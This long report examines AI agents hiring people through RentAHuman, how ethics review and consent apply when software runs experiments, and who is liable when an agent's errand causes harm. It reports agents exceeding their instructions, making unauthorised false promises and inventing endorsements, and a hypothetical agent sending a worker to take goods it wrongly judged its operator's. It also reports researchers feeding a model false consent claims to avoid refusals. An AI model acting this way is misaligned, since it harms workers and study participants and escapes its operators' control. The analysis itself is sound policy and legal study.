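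Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services on the site in its first weeks and earned nothing in two days. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him even at $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs. One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but he got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

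Rogers's account covers only two days in one city, so his earnings are weak evidence about other workers. His account is more useful as evidence about the customers. According to Becher, Rogers concluded that people at AI start-ups were closely directing the supposedly independent agents to promote their companies. If so, people chose the tasks and the agents passed on the instructions.

### What 303 listings contained

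In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report what they describe as the first measurement of a marketplace of this kind. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 bounties that RentAHuman showed publicly through its API. The bounties dated from 5 to 20 February, with none from the 18th or 19th, and 57% came from the first five days.

| Status of the bounty | Number | Share |
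|---|---|---|
| Open | 168 | 55.4% |
| Cancelled | 50 | 16.5% |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 | 12.9% |
| Completed | 37 | 12.2% |
| Partly filled | 9 | 3.0% |

The homepage advertised 12,049 bounties on the same day. Mehta and Deshkumar trace the difference to the number of places in each bounty. A listing that asks 500 people to do the same thing is one bounty with 500 places, and the 303 bounties had exactly 12,049 places in total. The exact match makes it more likely that the site was counting places in the bounties then on display, although Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the homepage figure covers the site's whole history. If the site still counted this way in March, the 11,300 bounties in Becher's article were also places, and there were far fewer separate jobs.

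Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke listings, with a median of $25. The site advertises work in the physical world, but 91.7% of the bounties allowed remote work. Few bounties required workers to go to a particular place, though the exact number is unclear because the paper gives it as 14 and also as 8.3%, which would be 25.

### How many listings came from software

The identifier on each bounty shows how its poster logged in. Mehta and Deshkumar used it to sort the bounties into three channels.

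| Channel | Bounties | Share | Views | Applications | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% | 389,421 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
| API | 52 | 17.2% | 102,614 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 15.5% | 76,913 | 3,654 | 0.3% |

Ninety-nine bounties, or 32.7%, came through the API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound because an agent that controls a browser looks like an ordinary website user. It is a lower bound for posts by software in general, but not for posts by AI agents, because a person can write a short script that posts through the API or tell a chatbot exactly what to post. The share of bounties that agents wrote on their own initiative could therefore be higher or lower than 32.7%.

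Software probably published many of the 99 posts. In 42% of cases, the next post followed in less than a minute, compared with 17% on the website. Several accounts reused nearly identical wording. One system asked workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person writing to strangers.

However, an ordinary script would leave the same traces. The account names, which included "Claude" and "Cursor Agent", are not conclusive either, because users can change them and one account used three different names. Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 bounties, so a few users' habits largely determine the result. The share from the API and MCP also fell to 24.3% after the first five days, which suggests some of the early activity was people trying out a new site.

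### Tasks that looked abusive

Two researchers independently labelled all 303 bounties. They decided whether each bounty was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six categories. They discussed disagreements and treated a bounty as harmless if they still could not agree.

| Category | Bounties | Share of 303 | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places, organisations or people | 12 | 4.0% | $10 |
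| Creating accounts for someone else's use | 8 | 2.6% | $13 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | 1.7% | $1 |
| Abusing referral schemes and promotions | 5 | 1.7% | $4 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | 1.3% | $60 an hour |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | 0.3% | $60 |

All the referral bounties came through the API or MCP, as did most of the bounties for gathering information and three of the five for manipulating social media. The account creation and impersonation categories also included bounties posted through the website, so people were also using the site for abuse without an agent.

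The information category includes some tasks that appear harmless. Seven of its 12 bounties came from one system that paid people to phone an organisation and report what they learned, such as a public library's opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar include them because the same method could help someone prepare a fraud or a break-in. Their concern about the method is reasonable, but it does not make those seven calls abusive.

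The number of abusive bounties is uncertain. The paper's categories add up to 35, or 11.6% of the sample, and may count two bounties twice. Elsewhere the paper gives a total of 51, or 16.8%. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people hire people, involved abuse. The definitions differ, but RentAHuman's early listings do not look unusually bad by comparison.

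The labels are also less certain than the paper suggests. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first decision. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers disagreed on 24 bounties, so they agreed on 279 of 303, or 92.1%. If each marked about 17% of the bounties as relevant to security, they would agree on about 72% by chance, and kappa would be (0.921 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.72. Even if chance agreement were 50%, practically the lowest possible value here, kappa would be at most 0.84. A kappa of 0.72 is still fairly good agreement, so the categories are usable as rough estimates.

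Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple filters could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules to flag signs such as payment outside the site or very large numbers of cheap places. The rules flagged 52 bounties, with only one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 bounties, so the test shows that the rules fit this sample. New listings would test them better, especially once posters learned to avoid the telltale words. Still, the result supports the narrower point that the site was not screening out even obvious cases.

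### Applications, completed jobs and unpaid work

Few of the bounties posted in this sample led to a completed task. Workers sent 29,953 applications, according to the totals for the three channels. The paper also gives the figure as 50,953, but only the smaller number matches its other calculations. The median bounty attracted 29 applications, and one attracted 7,815.

The figures for filled places conflict more seriously. According to one passage, 295 of the 303 bounties were at least partly filled. That cannot be right, because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The number probably refers to individual places, which would mean workers had filled 2.4% of the 12,049 places. The totals by channel give only 0.8%, so nearly all the places were empty on either figure.

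Some people may have worked without being hired. One of the two researchers applied for a job that asked workers to follow an Instagram page as part of the application. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster got the follow but never accepted the application and paid nothing. Escrow did not protect the researcher because it covers only workers whom a customer has accepted.

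Mehta and Deshkumar think this is widespread, because 35 of the 37 completed bounties showed no filled places. Posters may instead have closed bounties after losing interest, paid someone outside the site, or used the wrong button, and a new site may record such things badly. The test application proves that a worker can lose out in this way, but one case cannot show how often it happens. Measuring that would require following a sample of workers from application to payment.

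The sample is also limited to the first weeks of a new site and to bounties that were public when the researchers looked. It omits private messages between workers and customers, as well as direct bookings, in which an agent messages a worker without posting a bounty. The study therefore cannot confirm or refute Tani's later figure of 5,500 completed jobs.

### Whether workers know whom they work for

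RentAHuman's records include a field for the type of poster. Of the 303 bounties, 300 were labelled "human", two "other" and one "founder". Mehta and Deshkumar report that every bounty from the API and MCP was labelled "human". They also describe one API account that used "other", which seems to contradict this, but the exception would hardly change the result.

The label is probably uniform because of a default setting rather than deliberate lying. Either way, a label that hardly ever changes gives workers almost no information. It may be correct for most of the 204 bounties from the website. Workers on a site that advertises AI employers could mistake a person for an agent as easily as the reverse.

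A worker who knows that the customer is an AI agent may still not know who is behind it. Rogers knew he was messaging software when Adi offered him the flower delivery, and he could see that the errand promoted a start-up. Someone who telephones a library for an unnamed customer knows much less about the purpose, because the instructions are the same whether the customer wants the opening hours for a directory or a burglary. If the purpose is criminal, the caller's ignorance of it may affect their liability.

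The staff at Andon Market know that Luna is software, that Andon Labs employs them and what the shop is for, even if they learned some of this late. When Luna makes a mistake, they can complain to the company. By contrast, a RentAHuman worker with a complaint may have only a chat window and an account name that can be changed.

Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the site show whether each bounty came through the website, the API or MCP, and label its posters accurately. They also want warnings on risky kinds of task, and rules that stop customers from closing a bounty that has applicants without paying or formally rejecting them. The payment rule would have helped their own researcher, who did the job and received nothing for it. Better labels would help workers recognise software, but would not tell them who ordered a task or why, which they also need to know to judge it.

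## Consent and ethics review when the experimenter is software

Someone who takes an errand from an unnamed customer may never learn who ordered it or why. A study participant has a stronger claim to that information, because US research rules require the consent form to give the study's purpose and a contact for questions. However, those rules bind only some experimenters, and they are written on the assumption that the experimenter is a person, since their definition of a human subject describes the investigator as "professional or student".

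### Studies that no board has to approve

The Common Rule got its name because 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same basic policy as HHS in 1991. It applies only to research with a federal connection, and its main sanction is financial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies may not use federal money to pay for human-subjects research that doesn't meet the policy's requirements. An agency can also end its support for a project if the institution seriously violates them.

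A company that pays for its own experiments has no federal funding to lose, and neither does a private person who pays for an AI agent to run them. State and local laws still apply, so some of these studies may face other requirements. But if a federally funded laboratory and a hobbyist ran the same closed-loop experiment on the same people, the federal policy would require only the laboratory to seek approval or qualify for an exemption.

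This gap already affects research on AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recruited people through the testing service UserTesting in August 2026, paid them $10 each to try one of three ways of controlling what an AI assistant may do, and received 121 complete submissions. The study had no institutional sponsor, and because the researchers had no access to an ethics board, nobody reviewed it or determined that it was exempt.

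They disclosed this in their article, and they told participants on the consent screen that taking part was voluntary and that anyone could stop by closing the page. The risk looks low. But participants had only the researchers' judgment to rely on, as they would have in a more dangerous study.

Even a federally funded study may be exempt if it uses only "benign behavioral interventions", such as puzzles or online games, and adults agree to them in advance. Judging coin flips would probably qualify if the researchers also met the conditions on handling the answers. The investigator must have no reason to think participants will find the task offensive or embarrassing. A researcher who never looks at what the software has chosen easily meets the literal wording of that condition, so a sounder test is whether the limits on the software rule out offensive material.

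An agent may also begin involving people partway through a task. If research begins without human subjects and later adds them, the policy requires a board to approve the change first, unless an exemption or waiver applies. An agent that starts by analysing a dataset and then decides to run an experiment on strangers would have to wait for that approval. It will reliably wait only if its operator has blocked its means of contacting people.

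Ethics boards also differ in how binding their decisions are. In the United States, an institution's officials cannot approve covered research unless its board has approved it. In the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, the ethics committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The faculty's researchers are responsible for carrying out their projects.

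### What the platforms require

A recruitment platform could close part of the gap, because everyone who recruits through it has to accept its terms. Prolific offers researchers a guide to preparing ethics applications, covering consent, privacy and payment, but leaves each institution's ethics board to decide what information the board needs. Universities add their own expectations. The University of Waterloo's *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels*, for example, applies the principles of Canada's national research ethics policy to this kind of recruitment. Neither the platform's guide nor university rules help much when the experimenter belongs to no institution.

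Pay is easier to regulate than ethics approval. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least the equivalent of £6 an hour, according to Terms.Law, a website that scores companies' terms with an automated system. A minimum like this works whether a person or an agent sets the pay, since the platform can calculate the hourly rate from the payment and the length of the study. To check ethics approval, the platform would have to confirm that a board exists and that the board approved this particular study.

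Prolific encourages researchers to automate their studies, but it treats AI agents among its participants as a fault. Since 31 March 2026, under its *100 Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, Prolific has given researchers credits worth twice the reward when its checks flag a participant as an AI agent. The offer does not cover participants who discover that the experimenter is an AI agent.

### The Facebook and Zurich experiments

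People ran the two best-known online experiments without participants' consent, using software to deliver the material. The first was Facebook's study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. According to Swissinfo, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the company in 2014 for covertly manipulating thousands of news feeds to see how friends' positive or negative posts affected users' moods. Facebook defended the experiment as a way to test the emotional effect of its service, but later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way.

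A company that pays for such a test itself falls outside the Common Rule. Users could not refuse because nobody had told them about the test, and the public criticism came too late to protect them.

In the second case, an ethics committee did examine the plan. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. The forum has 3.8 million members, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Over four months, the researchers posted 1,783 of these comments, The Decoder reports, or about 15 a day. In some of them, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

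To tailor each reply to the poster, the researchers used a separate model to infer the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. 404 Media reported that in the prompt for this step, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. They also wrote that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Training a model to refuse unethical requests is therefore no substitute for review, because the person who writes the prompt can give the model false information.

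Swissinfo reported that the faculty's ethics committee received the proposal in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one with AI bots. According to an article reposted in the AI Incident Database, however, the committee received notice only a month before the controversy. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow these recommendations.

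Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defense of the study. They said that forum users ask for arguments against their views, so the comments gave them what they had requested. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They believed that the subject's importance to society justified breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The university also judged the risks minimal and the insights important.

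Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. She rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent is low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University saw harm to the forum, because its members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. The moderators objected to the false identities and pointed out that they willingly help researchers who ask beforehand.

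The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, asks why Reddit waited for the moderators' complaint if it had already detected some of the accounts.

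### Whether the Zurich study needed secrecy

A US board could have waived consent only if the study was low risk, could not practicably have been done without the waiver, and the waiver did not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants should also receive further information afterwards. The Reddit users learned of the experiment from the moderators.

The claim that the study required secrecy is open to doubt. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, describes persuasion experiments in which researchers told thousands of participants beforehand that they would be speaking with AI. The chatbots still moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The moderators of r/changemyview also noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded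 copy of the forum to study persuasion without experimenting on its members.

However, disclosure changes what a study measures. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks of hidden persuasion and by 0.36 after the single open conversation.

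Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. That supports the Zurich researchers' wish for a realistic setting, but not their method. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot, whereas the Reddit users thought they were talking to people. The small effect on opinions also does not show that the Zurich study was low-risk, since a false story of rape can hurt someone without changing their mind.

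Gilbert's objection would be hard to raise with a US review board because the approval criteria refer to risks to subjects. A member who only reads the forum is not a subject, but still loses something if nobody there can be trusted. Zurich's plan to consult communities addresses that loss better than the US criteria do.

Norms for studying forums are looser when researchers only read them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the examined papers using Reddit data mentioned ethics review or a similar term. An agent that can read a forum can usually also post replies, and replying to test people's reactions is an intervention, even if the forum is public.

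### Telling participants that software is the experimenter

The Common Rule does not specifically require consent information to say whether software designed or runs the study. But it does have a general requirement to give people the information "a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. An ethics board may also require any further information that would meaningfully protect participants' rights and welfare, so it can already require a statement about software.

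Whether a reasonable person would want to be told about the software depends on what it does. There is a strong case for telling participants when they are talking to an AI system, because people may confide different things to a program than to a person. A study that conceals this also loses the exemption for harmless tasks, unless participants agreed in advance to be misled.

The case for telling participants about the software is weaker when it only chooses the questions. A participant comparing sequences of coin flips has little reason to care who picked them, and every extra sentence in a consent form makes people less likely to read the rest. The case is stronger if no researcher has looked at the material. People tend to assume that someone responsible has checked what a university shows them, and some would decline to take part if they knew no one had.

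A useful notice could state briefly that a computer program chooses what participants will see, that no researcher checks each item first, and that a named person is responsible for the study. "This study uses AI" would be much less informative because it could also describe a study that uses a program to correct spelling. Even a good notice would offer limited protection once the study began. In the disclosure trial with a persuasive chatbot, telling people they were talking to an AI hardly changed its influence on them.

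### Approving a range of experiments in advance

If every new round counts as a change to the study, even quick approval by a single reviewer is too slow for a closed-loop experiment. The board must then either approve the full range of possible designs beforehand or require a pause after every round.

The policy usually makes researchers wait when their plans are unfinished. An agency can fund a project before its experiments are settled, but nobody may take part until a board has approved the project, unless the work is exempt or has a waiver. However, the approval criteria do not prevent a board from reviewing a whole range of experiments as one procedure. The board would then have to find that every experiment the software could choose meets the criteria, so it should examine the worst one in the range rather than a typical one.

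This is easy for AUTO-PSYCH's coin flips and AutoCog's product ratings, because even the worst choice is harmless. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a tighter limit for the Explore Science system, which could use only the tools that had ethics approval.

Free text is much harder to approve because the board can't read every possible text in advance to find the worst one. A second program could screen the text, but the board would need evidence of how often it fails. Suppose 1% of the texts an agent writes are harmful and the screening program catches 95% of them. About one text in 2,000 would be harmful and still get through. If 40 participants each read 30 different texts, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one participant would read a harmful text.

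A session can also be unacceptable even when each item in it is acceptable. For example, a participant who can tolerate one photograph of a car crash may not tolerate 60 in a row. The approved range therefore has to cover whole sessions, and also repeat participation if the system recruits from the same pool in every round.

### An invented example: a mood study that keeps getting stronger

A system might study how upsetting stories affect mood by asking participants to rate their mood from 0 to 100 before and after reading a story. Volunteers would already have graded the stories for intensity from 1 to 10.

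The system compares two theories. In the first, mood falls by 2 points for each step in intensity. In the second, mood falls at the same rate up to intensity 4, but people then go numb, so it never falls by more than 8 points.

The system tests one intensity at a time and picks the theory whose prediction is closer to the average fall. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the number of people *n* it needs for a 95% chance of picking the right theory is:

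n = (2 × 1.645 × 15 / D)²

Here D is the difference between the two predictions, and 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

| Intensity | Fall under the first theory | Fall under the second theory | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 609 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 153 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 39 |
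| 10 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 17 |

A system that looks for the most informative experiment will choose intensity 10 because the mild stories can't tell these theories apart, not because the calculation aims to upset people. If the next theory fits all the results so far and its predictions differ only for stronger stories, the most informative story will be stronger than any in the collection, and a system that can write stories may write it.

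Adding a penalty for distress to the formula might not help. If the first theory is right, 17 people at intensity 10 lose 340 mood points between them, while 153 people at intensity 6 lose 1,836. A system that minimised the total loss would still choose the strongest stories. A board has to consider the risk to each person, so there needs to be a limit on what any one person may experience.

Before the first round, the board would need to set at least these limits:

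- **Material:** a closed collection of stories that people have read, with a maximum intensity of, say, 6, and no stories written by the system.
- **Exposure:** a maximum number of upsetting stories per session, and no second session for the same person.
- **Participants:** adults only, with a screening question that lets people with a recent bereavement or depression leave without losing pay.
- **Stopping:** an automatic pause if several people quit early or finish in a much worse mood than they started, until a named researcher has looked at the data.
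- **Consent:** a description of the strongest story anyone might read, even if the first round uses mild ones.
- **Changes:** a rule that anything outside these limits needs new approval, however informative it would be.

Software outside the agent's control should enforce the limits, just as separate software enforced the consent gate at Stanford. The cost would be modest. At $2 a session, testing 153 people at intensity 6 costs $306, compared with $34 for 17 people at intensity 10.

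The mood study could also lose its legal exemption from ethics review partway through. A mildly sad story might fit the exemption for harmless tasks, but a graphic account of a child's death probably would not. Without a limit on how upsetting the stories can get, the study could need review after two rounds without anyone noticing.

### Complaints, withdrawals and promises

The contact named on a consent form could in practice be an agent, since a program can answer participants' messages on Prolific. That is acceptable for questions about payment. But if a participant writes that a story has brought back memories of an assault, this may be an unanticipated problem, which researchers must report promptly to the board. Such a message needs to reach a person quickly, as the monitoring in the Explore Science study allowed.

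Participants can withdraw during a session by closing the page. Withdrawing afterwards is more complicated in a closed-loop experiment, because the system may have already used their answers to design the next round. Researchers can delete the answers and repeat the analysis, but they cannot change what later participants have already seen. If nobody recorded which answers came from whom, even deletion may be impossible. The Common Rule provides for telling participants about the consequences of withdrawing where appropriate, and it seems clearly appropriate here.

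Participants have reason to rely on a promise in an approved consent form because the researchers must run the study as the board approved it. For federally supported research, an authorised person has also accepted the policy's obligations on the institution's behalf. If an agent promises a bonus or confidentiality on its own initiative, no board has seen the promise and the operator may not know about it. The false promises that AI Village agents drafted would have left participants dependent on the organisers' goodwill.

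The two kinds of promise look the same to participants. Researchers should therefore honour their agent's promises whenever they can, regardless of whether contract law would require them to pay a $5 bonus. They can prevent most such cases by giving the agent approved text for consent, pay and privacy. A fixed consent screen is not quite enough, because the agent can still make promises later when it answers messages. In covered research, consent text also may not ask participants to give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. An agent might include such terms if it copied them from a commercial website.

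### How much review AI-run studies need

One position is that existing review is enough when the procedure is fixed. A board judges what happens to participants, and a sequence of coin flips is equally harmless whether a student or a program selected it. Software may also follow an approved script more consistently than a research assistant. On this view, extra requirements for AI would take up boards' time without making anyone safer. The Zurich case partly supports this argument, because people planned the deception and read every comment before posting it, so more human involvement of that kind would not have helped.

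This argument is convincing when the range of material is closed and harmless. It is less convincing when the researchers have fixed only the agent's instructions, because the same instructions can produce very different experiments.

Others would add disclosure and a named human investigator. Software cannot lose a grant or receive a formal warning, so the duties in the rules have no effect unless a person accepts them. A name also gives participants someone to contact. After the Reddit experiment, the University of Zurich withheld the researchers' identities on privacy grounds, and the researchers, writing from an anonymous email account, declined to answer 404 Media's questions. The main objection is that a name can be a formality, as when a professor signs for dozens of automated studies and watches none of them. The investigator would also have to be reachable during data collection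 and able to stop it.

The most restrictive position is that researchers should not delegate some studies to software. Boards approve stressful research partly because they expect an experimenter to notice when someone is struggling and to depart from the script. Participants in distress do not always say so or close the page, so limits written in advance cannot replace an experimenter's attention. The concern is greatest in studies that combine deception with painful topics or that involve people vulnerable to pressure, for whom the Common Rule already requires additional safeguards.

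Human experimenters also miss distress, and may pressure people to continue. A ban would mainly bind those who already submit to review, while a private operator could go ahead. Even so, whoever wants to delegate such a study to software should bear the burden of proof. They could first show, in sessions where a person is also watching, that the software detects distress at least as reliably as the person does. Asking for that evidence would be excessive for a three-minute task with coin flips.

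## Who is responsible when an agent's instructions cause harm

A reviewed study has a named investigator who is responsible for what happens to participants, but there may be no such person when an AI agent sends someone on an errand. If the errand leads to a crime or an accident, courts have to decide who is legally responsible, and each party may have known only part of what was happening.

### One errand and the parties to it

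Suppose an English company that hires out sound equipment tells its AI agent to get back everything its clients haven't returned. The agent finds an old invoice for two loudspeakers, wrongly concludes that the client still has them, and traces him to a storage unit. An email in the company's files contains the door code. The agent posts a £40 job on a marketplace such as RentAHuman to collect the loudspeakers, describes them as the company's property, and gives the worker the code.

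The worker lets himself in and takes two loudspeakers the client bought elsewhere. On the way out, one slides off his trolley and breaks the foot of a woman who rents the next unit.

| Party | Information it had | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Agents sometimes misread records and exceed their instructions; nothing about this errand | Training, built-in refusals, warnings to customers |
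| Operator (the hire company) | The goal, and the agent's access to files and money; not the address | The goal, the access, the budget, and whether a person checks each job |
| Agent | The invoice and the door code; no proof of who owned the loudspeakers | The address, the wording of the job, the choice of worker |
| Marketplace | The text of the job and the account that posted it | Screening of jobs, release of the payment |
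| Worker | The address, the code and the claim of ownership | Whether to go in, and how carefully to load the trolley |
| Client and neighbour | Nothing | Nothing that would have prevented the harm |

The agent made the decisive mistake, but it is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. Any liability depends on what somebody else did, knew or failed to do.

### Why the worker is probably not a thief

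Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a mental element such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Theft in English law requires dishonesty and an intention to permanently deprive the owner of the goods. If a worker takes loudspeakers that he believes belong to the company that sent him, he lacks the mental element.

If the company had wanted to steal them, the worker would be an innocent agent, a person who carries out a criminal act for someone else without knowing it is criminal. The law treats whoever sent him as the thief. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the doctrine with Saunders and Archer, an old English case. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

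The worker loses this protection if he knows what he is part of. To be liable as an accessory, someone who helps or encourages a crime must know at least its essential facts. According to Krook, a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may also have the required mental element. Instructions to come after midnight and keep away from the security guard would have given him good reason to ask.

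### The argument that nobody may be liable

Innocent agency requires a guilty person who directed the innocent one. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that there may be no such person when an AI agent plans the crime, because software cannot have a guilty mind. He considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would each be liable in five situations: an agent that goes beyond a lawful goal, a user who wants a crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a chain of several agents.

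Of Krook's 20 answers on whether a party is liable, only one is a clear yes, for the user who wants the crime. Ten depend on facts such as knowledge or negligence, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

This count overstates the gap. Five of the nine negative answers concern the agent, which cannot be liable in any of the situations. A victim needs only one liable party, and Krook accepts that the worker could be liable in all five situations, depending on what they knew.

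The loudspeaker errand still fits his first situation, in which the user, the developer and the worker all lack a guilty mind. But if an employee had misread the invoice and sent a courier to the wrong place, nobody would have committed theft either, because an honest mistake is not theft.

The gap in responsibility appears when a person in the agent's place would have been guilty. Suppose the agent's log shows that it had identified the loudspeakers as someone else's and still told a worker to collect them, because that would meet its goal. A manager who did this would be guilty of theft even though an innocent worker took the loudspeakers, but when software gives the instruction, there may be nobody who is guilty of theft.

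Krook's argument is scholarly, and he cites no court judgment about a worker directed by an agent. The closest case he discusses is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence after a chatbot had encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 treated the chatbot's encouragement as one reason for the crime but did not decide whether the chatbot or its maker was culpable. Unlike the worker in the storage unit, Chail also intended to commit a crime.

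### Recklessness and corporate crime

A user who did not intend harm can still be liable for offences that require only recklessness, which in English law means taking an unreasonable risk that one is aware of. In Krook's table for an agent that exceeds its goal, the user is not liable because they have no intent. But if the agent had told the worker to cut a padlock, for example, the charge could be criminal damage, for which recklessness is enough. A company that had received complaints about wrong collections and let the agent continue unchecked could face that charge. It would still not be guilty of theft, because theft requires dishonesty and recklessness is not enough.

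The gap in liability is wider in one respect than Krook describes. He says that a user who plans one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind that the user foresaw as possible, citing the 1984 decision Chan Wing-siu. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in R v Jogee in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so a user who deploys an agent to commit one crime may escape liability for a larger one that the user foresaw but did not intend.

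It can also be hard to show that a company had the state of mind a crime requires. Krook explains that English courts look for a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". If the company leaves collections to software, its senior people may never have thought about them. He suggests borrowing the Australian approach of systems intentionality, which treats a company's policies and working methods as evidence of its state of mind. A company that sent people into buildings without checking ownership could then be reckless even if no director had considered the risk. Krook acknowledges that applying this approach to AI companies would require changing the law.

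He also proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge. He likens a user's agent to an animal that its keeper knows is dangerous. The comparison fits an operator, who decides what the agent can access and could have kept door codes out of its files.

Strict liability is much less suitable for the worker. It would remove the protection of innocent agency from the person with the least information, who earns £40 for the job. Prosecutors might also use it too readily against workers because, as Krook himself points out, the worker may be the only person they can identify.

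### What the owner and the neighbour could claim

Criminal law is only part of the answer, because the client wants his loudspeakers back and the neighbour wants compensation. Under the common law, the judge-made rules that English and American courts share, a person who deliberately enters someone's property or takes their goods is generally liable even if he honestly thought he was allowed to. The client can therefore sue the worker, even though criminal law protects the worker, and can also sue the company if it authorised the collection.

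Whether a company is responsible for its AI agent's instructions depends on how a court treats the agent's messages. In the law of principal and agent, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and whose authorised acts bind the principal. An AI agent does not have this legal status, and Krook says that granting it would take legislation. A court could reach much the same result by treating the software as the company's means of communication.

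In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that the chatbot on its website gave a customer. The errand is a harder case, because the agent chose the address and decided by itself to send someone there. But the company had asked for its equipment back and given the agent the means to hire people.

The neighbour would probably sue for negligence. She would have to show that someone owed her a duty of reasonable care, broke it and caused her foreseeable harm. The worker who loaded the trolley is the obvious defendant, but he may have no savings or insurance. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but a business usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's. If the worker is a contractor, she would have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps by letting software hire someone to move heavy equipment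 without asking about experience.

Krook doubts that users will often be liable for negligence, because an agent's decisions are hard to foresee. But a claimant ordinarily has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. Krook accepts that foreseeability will become easier to show as the risks become better known. Agents in the AI Village have already invented endorsements and emailed strangers, so it is difficult to argue that a mistaken instruction is unforeseeable.

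Krook mentions a much-debated formula for deciding when someone is negligent:

P × L > B

P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Krook takes B to be the expected benefit of the activity, and worries that developers will claim enormous benefits for AI. In the usual version, from the American judge Learned Hand, B is the burden of taking the precaution that would have prevented the harm. The general benefits of AI would then not justify omitting a precaution such as a phone call.

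Suppose one collection in 200 goes to the wrong place and the average loss is £3,000, so the expected loss is £15 per job. If an employee can confirm ownership in ten minutes, at a cost of about £4, failing to check is negligent under this test. If only one job in 2,000 went wrong, the expected loss would be £1.50 and the test would not require a check on every job, though it might still require one before sending somebody into a locked building.

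A claim against the developer would be harder to win. Under the English Bolam rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. Nobody bypassed the developer's safeguards here, so the developer could not argue that a user broke the chain of causation by deliberately doing so. A court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have made the model verify ownership first. The marketplace is an unlikely defendant, because the listing looked like an ordinary collection.

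### When the worker gets hurt

Employment status matters even more if the worker is the one injured. An employee can usually claim sick pay and cover for workplace accidents. A self-employed worker depends on insurance they have bought themselves, and an ordinary private car policy may not cover paid deliveries.

Gig workers already face this problem without AI agents. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a call for governments to act on gig work, people injured on the job said they had no compensation, sick pay or income while they recovered. Workers also said they spent 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay, and some reported that ratings and bonuses pushed them to accept unsafe work. An agent that rates workers and sets their pay could create the same pressure.

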